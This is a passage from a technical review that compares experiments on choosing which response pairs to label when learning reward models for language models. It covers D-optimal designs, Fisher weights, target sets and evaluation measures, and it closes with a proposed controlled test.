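At β = 0.02, the policy writes mostly top responses, and errors in the learned reward among them do about ten times as much harm as errors among the other responses. At β = 0.1, the policy still writes many ordinary responses, so errors outside the top group do more harm. The formula therefore favours targeting the best responses under strong optimisation and covering responses broadly under light optimisation. It assumes that the learned reward depends only on the true reward, so it leaves out errors that give equally good responses different rewards, such as a bonus for apologies.

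Their experiments use rubrics, lists of criteria that a language model checks, instead of a reward model fitted to comparisons. GPT-4.1 refined each rubric by looking for what distinguishes two responses to the same prompt. When both responses came from a stronger model (Gemini 2.5 Pro), the policy trained on the rubric beat a fixed opponent on 26.5% of health prompts and 42.2% of finance prompts. When they came from a weaker model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), it won on 22.4% and 39.1%. With four diverse pairs of strong responses, it won on 34.4% and 49.6%. GPT-4.1 also judged the contests, to rule out a mismatch between the judge and the source of the rubrics. The results favour questions about top responses, and the gain from using four diverse pairs suggests that coverage still matters among those responses.

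A developer who wants such comparisons must first find the responses, because the starting model rarely writes them. A stronger model might supply them, but Zhang and colleagues warn that a reward model trained naively on a stronger model's responses may learn superficial features of that model's writing. The usual remedy for overoptimisation is to collect fresh human labels as the policy changes, which they describe as costly and slow. However, this adds the policy's new responses to the query pool, which reallocating labels within the old pool cannot do.

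## What experiments on preference data show about the choice of target

Most experiments on preference data test whether designed questions beat random ones. They usually do, but that doesn't show which targets a design should have. Comparisons between criteria are more informative, because every criterion has a target set even if its users never name one. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) recommends D-optimality over G-optimality, partly because D-optimality doesn't require specifying which predictions matter. But when labels are equally informative, choosing D-optimality means choosing the pool as the target set, by Kiefer and Wolfowitz's theorem.

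In *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026) learn a user's taste in images and aim for precision on a chosen set of image descriptions, which they specify separately from the query pool. In every other row of the table, the main design targets the pairs in its own query pool.

| Study and data | Query pool | Features | Labels |
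|---|---|---|---|
| *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Anthropic dialogues | 2,000 prompts, 2 responses each | 36 | Up to 1,000 comparisons |
| The same paper, Nectar | 2,000 prompts, 5 responses each | 100 | Up to 500 rankings |
| Thekumparampil and colleagues, TREC-DL and BEIR-COVID | One question with 100 answers from each | 100 | 100 to 1,000 rankings |
| The same paper, Nectar | 30,000 prompts, 7 responses each | 100 | 100 to 1,000 rankings |
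| Shen and colleagues, Anthropic Helpful and Harmless | 500 new prompts per round, 10 responses each | Last layer of a small network | Batches of 125 to 1,000 comparisons |
| Schacht and colleagues, generated images | Image prompts built from a fixed vocabulary | CLIP embeddings | 60 to 300 four-way choices |

(CLIP is a model that represents images and text as vectors in one shared space.)

### The largest error and the order of pairs

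An appendix to *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* reports the largest reward error and the ranking loss for the same designs. The data are simulated, with 400 questions, two answers to each, 36 features and 500 labels. All the designs are D-optimal for the same pool and differ only in their Fisher weights. The paper's design uses equal weights. The plug-in designs also use equal weights for the first 100 to 400 labels, then estimate the weights from those labels and use a weighted D-optimal design for the rest. The last row uses the true weights, which a developer wouldn't know. The table gives averages over 100 runs, with standard errors.

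| Fisher weights in the design | Largest squared reward error | Ranking loss |
|---|---|---|
| Treated as equal | 15.8 ± 1.1 | 0.107 ± 0.002 |
| Estimated from 400 labels | 19.8 ± 1.5 | 0.104 ± 0.003 |
| Estimated from 300 labels | 30.5 ± 3.0 | 0.103 ± 0.002 |
| Estimated from 200 labels | 65.8 ± 13.7 | 0.114 ± 0.003 |
| Estimated from 100 labels | 100.4 ± 10.7 | 0.142 ± 0.003 |
| True weights | 9.2 ± 0.8 | 0.092 ± 0.002 |

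With two answers per question, the ranking loss is the share of pairs in the wrong order. Estimating the weights from 300 labels nearly doubles the largest squared error compared with equal weights. It also gives a slightly lower ranking loss, but the difference is about 1.4 standard errors, too small to separate the two methods.

The likely reason is that a plug-in design neglects pairs that look lopsided in the early labels. Some of these pairs aren't lopsided, and even for those that are, the estimated gap can be far from the true one. But most of them probably do have a clear winner, so a large error in the gap still leaves them in the right order. This fits Zhao and Jun's argument that precision on such pairs is wasted if the goal is to order them.

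The true weights give the best result on both measures. Weighting made the estimate for the worst pair less precise in the earlier example with three responses, but a pool of 400 pairs probably has several ways to cover each direction, so a design can avoid lopsided questions with little loss of precision. The large errors in the plug-in rows therefore come from poor estimates of the weights, not from weighting itself. After 100 labels on 36 features, the large-sample standard error on the worst near-tied pair is at least 1.2. A tied pair can easily appear to have a gap of 2.4, which would lower its Fisher weight from 0.25 to 0.08.

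Every target set that depends on estimated gaps has the same weakness. In this simulation, estimates from about three labels per feature increased the ranking loss, while estimates from eight or more barely changed it. If the same ratio held for 4,096 features, a developer would need about 34,000 labels before estimated weights stopped making the ranking worse.

The paper acknowledges that its own designs may not be optimal for ranking, since they minimise the largest prediction error instead.

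### Two methods with the same target

The same paper simulates annotators for its experiments on Anthropic dialogues and Nectar (a set of prompts with several models' answers). It turns each prompt and each response into a 768-dimensional vector, then randomly projects these vectors down to 6 dimensions for the Anthropic data and 10 for Nectar. Multiplying every number in the prompt's vector by every number in the response's vector gives 36 features for Anthropic and 100 for Nectar. The paper then fits a weight vector to the real preferences in the dataset and uses it to generate simulated preferences.

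On the Anthropic data, the D-optimal design needed 300 comparisons to reach the lowest ranking loss that its closest competitors reached with 1,000. Those competitors were uniform sampling, Das and colleagues' Active Preference Optimization (APO), and a D-optimal design based on the average features of each prompt's two responses.

The threefold difference in labels between the D-optimal design and APO must come from how the two methods choose or fit their questions, not from the target. APO also targets every pair in the pool, and over many rounds its questions should approach a D-optimal design.

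The design based on average features is chosen to estimate the average reward of a prompt's two responses precisely. This target makes little sense for comparisons, because comparing the two responses gives information only about the difference in their rewards. The design still did about as well as APO. Differences in execution can therefore matter as much as a large change of target, so it is risky to credit the target when one published method beats another.

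On Nectar, the D-optimal design needed 150 rounds to match APO's best result after 500. This comparison is less fair, because each round of the D-optimal design collects a ranking of five responses. The paper adapts APO by splitting each list into pairs, which implies one comparison per round. A ranking of five tied responses has the Fisher information of about 5.4 independent comparisons, so 150 rankings provide about as much information as 800 comparisons. The saving is real if annotators rank five responses as quickly as they compare two, but it isn't evidence that the D-optimal design chooses better pairs.

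The paper also tests a method that groups similar prompts and samples only from the central prompt of each group. Tuning set the number of groups to six for the Anthropic data. Six pairs can cover at most six of the 36 directions, so most reward differences have infinite variance, and the fit is possible only because of the penalty on large weights. This method was not among the closest competitors.

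Thekumparampil and colleagues also compare a D-optimal design with clustering on TREC-DL and BEIR-COVID, which come from search and question answering, and on a larger sample of Nectar. They draw the true weight vector at random and repeat each simulation 100 times. The D-optimal design had the lowest ranking loss on all three datasets. One clustering method, DBSCAN, did no better than uniform sampling. Another, m-medoids, had the advantage of using the same number of different questions as the D-optimal design, but it ran out of memory on Nectar.

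Clustering selects typical questions, while a D-optimal design selects pairs whose difference vectors lie at the edge of the cloud. The results suggest that edge pairs are more useful for ordering a whole pool, at least when the reward is exactly linear. The results also depend on how many directions the pool spans. Thekumparampil and colleagues use 100 features, but for TREC-DL and BEIR-COVID they rank the answers to a single question. Because the question's vector never changes, the difference vectors span at most 10 directions. Their 30,000 Nectar prompts can span all 100, and they report that the design reduced the number of labels there about tenfold.

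A second set of experiments used richer embeddings and replaced the simulated answers with the real rankings in TREC-DL and BEIR-COVID. The D-optimal design again beat uniform sampling at every ranking length tested. These rankings have no random noise, so the experiments don't test how a design should divide labels between close pairs and pairs with a clear winner.

Both papers measure success on the same pairs that the D-optimal design targets. A developer who cares about new prompts, or about a few pairs in the pool, can't assume the same design would perform best.

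### How each measure weights close pairs

A ranking loss counts every misordered pair equally, whether the reward gap is 0.01 or 3. A design therefore reduces this loss as much by correctly ordering a nearly tied pair as by correctly ordering a pair with a large gap.

Accuracy on held-out labels may barely improve when a design helps the reward model order many more close pairs correctly, because annotators often disagree about those pairs. For a reward gap of 0.1, correcting the order of the two responses raises the expected accuracy on that pair from 47.5% to 52.5%. For a gap of 2, it raises the expected accuracy from 12% to 88%.

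Spearman's rank correlation, which Shen and colleagues use, gives close pairs even less weight. It depends on the squared difference between each response's true and estimated rank. Among 500 responses, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation by about 0.0000001, while swapping the best with the worst lowers it by 0.024, roughly 250,000 times as much. A ranking loss that counted every misordered pair among those responses would increase only 997 times as much from swapping the best and worst as from swapping neighbours.

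A criterion that targets close contests could therefore beat other criteria on ranking loss but do worse on Spearman correlation, even when both measures are applied to the same learned reward. Zhao and Jun report that their methods, which target close contests, consistently improve on existing ones in several kinds of experiment, including reward-model accuracy and best-of-N sampling. Ordering the closest pairs correctly adds little to either of these measures, so the gains probably come mainly from pairs with moderate gaps, where labels that would otherwise have gone to obvious winners can still change the learned order.

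### New prompts and the best of 500 responses

Shen and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing which response pairs to label. The responses come from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, the prompts come from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets, and an existing reward model acts as the annotator. In each round, every rule chooses a batch from about 20,000 candidate pairs, and a small neural network then learns a reward from all the labels so far. They test the learned reward on 2,000 prompts outside the query pool, with 500 responses each. The two measures are the Spearman correlation between learned and true rewards within each prompt, and the true reward of the response that the learned reward ranks first.

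This is a harder test of the pool as a target set, because the learned reward has to work on new prompts and picking the best of 500 responses can make a response up to 500 times as likely as under the original model. Two versions of D-optimality with estimated Fisher weights performed best on both measures and varied less between runs. One considers only the new batch, and the other also accounts for information from earlier labels. Each setting was run five times, and the ranking of methods was broadly the same for both datasets and all three language models.

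The competing rules differ in what they prefer to ask about:

- An entropy rule chooses the pairs whose predicted probability is closest to 50%.
- A maximum-difference rule chooses the pairs with the largest predicted reward gap.
- An unweighted rule applies D-optimality without Fisher weights.

The entropy rule resembles a design that targets close comparisons, but it isn't a fair test of one. It ignores the difference vectors, so it may choose two nearly identical responses, whose comparison carries almost no information about the weights. It also queries every close pair directly, even if a different comparison would better resolve which response is preferred. The maximum-difference rule pairs responses that look excellent with poor ones, so most of the labels are predictable. None of these rules concentrates labels on comparisons between the best response and its closest rivals, as a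 design for finding the best response would.

The unweighted rule is the most useful comparison because it differs from the simpler D-optimal rule only in ignoring Fisher weights. The weighted rule did better here, whereas weights estimated from a few hundred labels brought no clear benefit in the earlier simulation. One possible reason is that Shen and colleagues re-estimate the weights after every batch instead of once. Their measures also depend little on how precisely the size of large gaps is estimated, which suits a design that neglects lopsided pairs.

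Neither rule computes the exact D-optimal design. To save time, Shen and colleagues score each candidate as if all candidates were about to be labelled, then select the highest-scoring pairs. For the weighted rule, a pair's score is proportional to its Fisher weight times its prediction variance. The scores don't change as the batch fills, so a batch can contain many similar pairs. Smaller batches worked better for the two weighted rules, perhaps because the batches contained fewer duplicates or the weights were more up to date.

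Shen and colleagues also ran the experiment with comparisons between responses to different prompts. The test still ranked responses within each prompt, so only the query pool changed. In most cases all the rules needed fewer labels, and the entropy rule improved the most. A comparison between responses with similar rewards has a high Fisher weight. If the responses answer different prompts, they can also differ in many features, which makes the difference vector long, whereas similarly rewarded responses to one prompt are often similar texts. This is direct evidence that useful comparisons can lie outside the target set. Human annotators may find such comparisons harder than a reward model does, because they would have to judge, for example, whether a recipe is better than a piece of legal advice.

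### Choosing targets separately from questions

Schacht and colleagues minimise the average prediction variance over targets that they choose separately from their questions. Their system builds a prompt for an image generator in six steps, adding a word or phrase at each step. At every step, the user sees four images from four partial prompts and picks a favourite. The targets are the embeddings of a set of base prompts, such as "A photo of a gate", which describe an image's content before any style is added.

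GPT-4.1-mini simulates the user. For each of ten styles, including watercolour, cyberpunk and medieval, it receives a description and picks the image that fits best. The learned preferences are then used to predict its choices in ten new sequences, which contain 60 decisions in total. With the designed questions, accuracy was about 60%, compared with 25% for guessing, and stayed near 60% with only 10 training sequences. With random questions, accuracy fell as the number of training sequences decreased. Results are averaged over the ten styles and three splits of the data.

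Schacht and colleagues also simulate users whose taste follows a known weight vector. They measure the angle between the learned and true vectors and the error rate on new pairs of prompts. In their main example, a preference for warm, sunny images, the designed questions recovered the vector more efficiently on both measures. They report similar trends for medieval and technological styles.

These experiments compare designed questions with random ones, so they can't separate the benefit of the chosen targets from the benefit of having any design. The method can also optimise other criteria over the same possible prompts, including D-optimality and A-optimality, which minimises the average variance of the individual weights. A cleaner test would therefore run it once with the base prompts as targets and once with D-optimality, changing almost nothing else. Schacht and colleagues use D-optimality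 in an extension that writes prompts with GPT-2, but they measure the information in its questions and the variety of its prompts, not how well it predicts choices.

### A test that changes only the target

No comparison in the table changes only the target set while holding the pool, features and budget fixed. The simulation with different Fisher weights comes close, but its designs all cover the same pairs. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, even the features differ between rules, because each rule's labels train the network that produces the features for its next round. Comparing Zhao and Jun's greedy rule with the rule that always targets the widest confidence interval would come closer, because they differ only in their use of estimated reward gaps.

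There is also little evidence on how the choice of target affects trained policies. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* leaves reward models for language models to future work, Thekumparampil and colleagues leave alignment to future work, and Zhao and Jun call it an open question how a reward model's performance affects the final language model. Selecting the best of 500 responses tests the learned reward under some optimisation, but all the candidates come from the original model. Zhang and colleagues trained policies in their experiments with rubrics, but they changed which responses were available for comparison, so they tested the query pool rather than the target set.

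A direct test could start with 2,000 prompts and 12 responses to each, which gives 132,000 pairs. With 100 fixed features, 10,000 labels would allow a standard error of about 0.2 on every near-tied pair. The experimenters could spend the first 2,000 labels on a D-optimal design and share those answers between all the methods, so that each has the same estimates of the gaps. They would then spend the remaining 8,000 labels separately for each of these target sets:

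- all pairs in the pool
- all pairs, weighted by how close they appear to be
- each prompt's apparent best response against its rivals
- pairs of responses from a policy trained on the first 2,000 labels

All four designs would use the same optimiser, rounding procedure and method of fitting the reward. The query pool would also stay the same for the policy's responses, even though some of those responses would lie outside it.

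Each design needs a second version whose targets come from the true rewards, like the row with true Fisher weights in the earlier simulation. If this version did well and the ordinary one did badly, the target would be sound but too hard to identify from 2,000 labels. If both did badly, the target would be a poor choice.

Experimenters should score every learned reward on its largest and average error, how well it orders pairs, the quality of the response it chooses and the quality of a policy trained on it. They also need a source of labels that isn't exactly linear in the features. If simulated annotators follow the fitted model, the test leaves out the systematic errors that are one of the main reasons for labelling a policy's own responses. Using a separate reward model as the annotator, with random noise added to its choices, would keep those errors in the test and cost much less than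 human labels.

Five runs would probably be too few to reliably detect the difference between true and equal weights. In the simulation with 100 runs, the true weights lowered the ranking loss by 0.015 compared with equal weights, and the standard errors of the loss were 0.002 to 0.003. With five runs, each standard error would be about 0.01.
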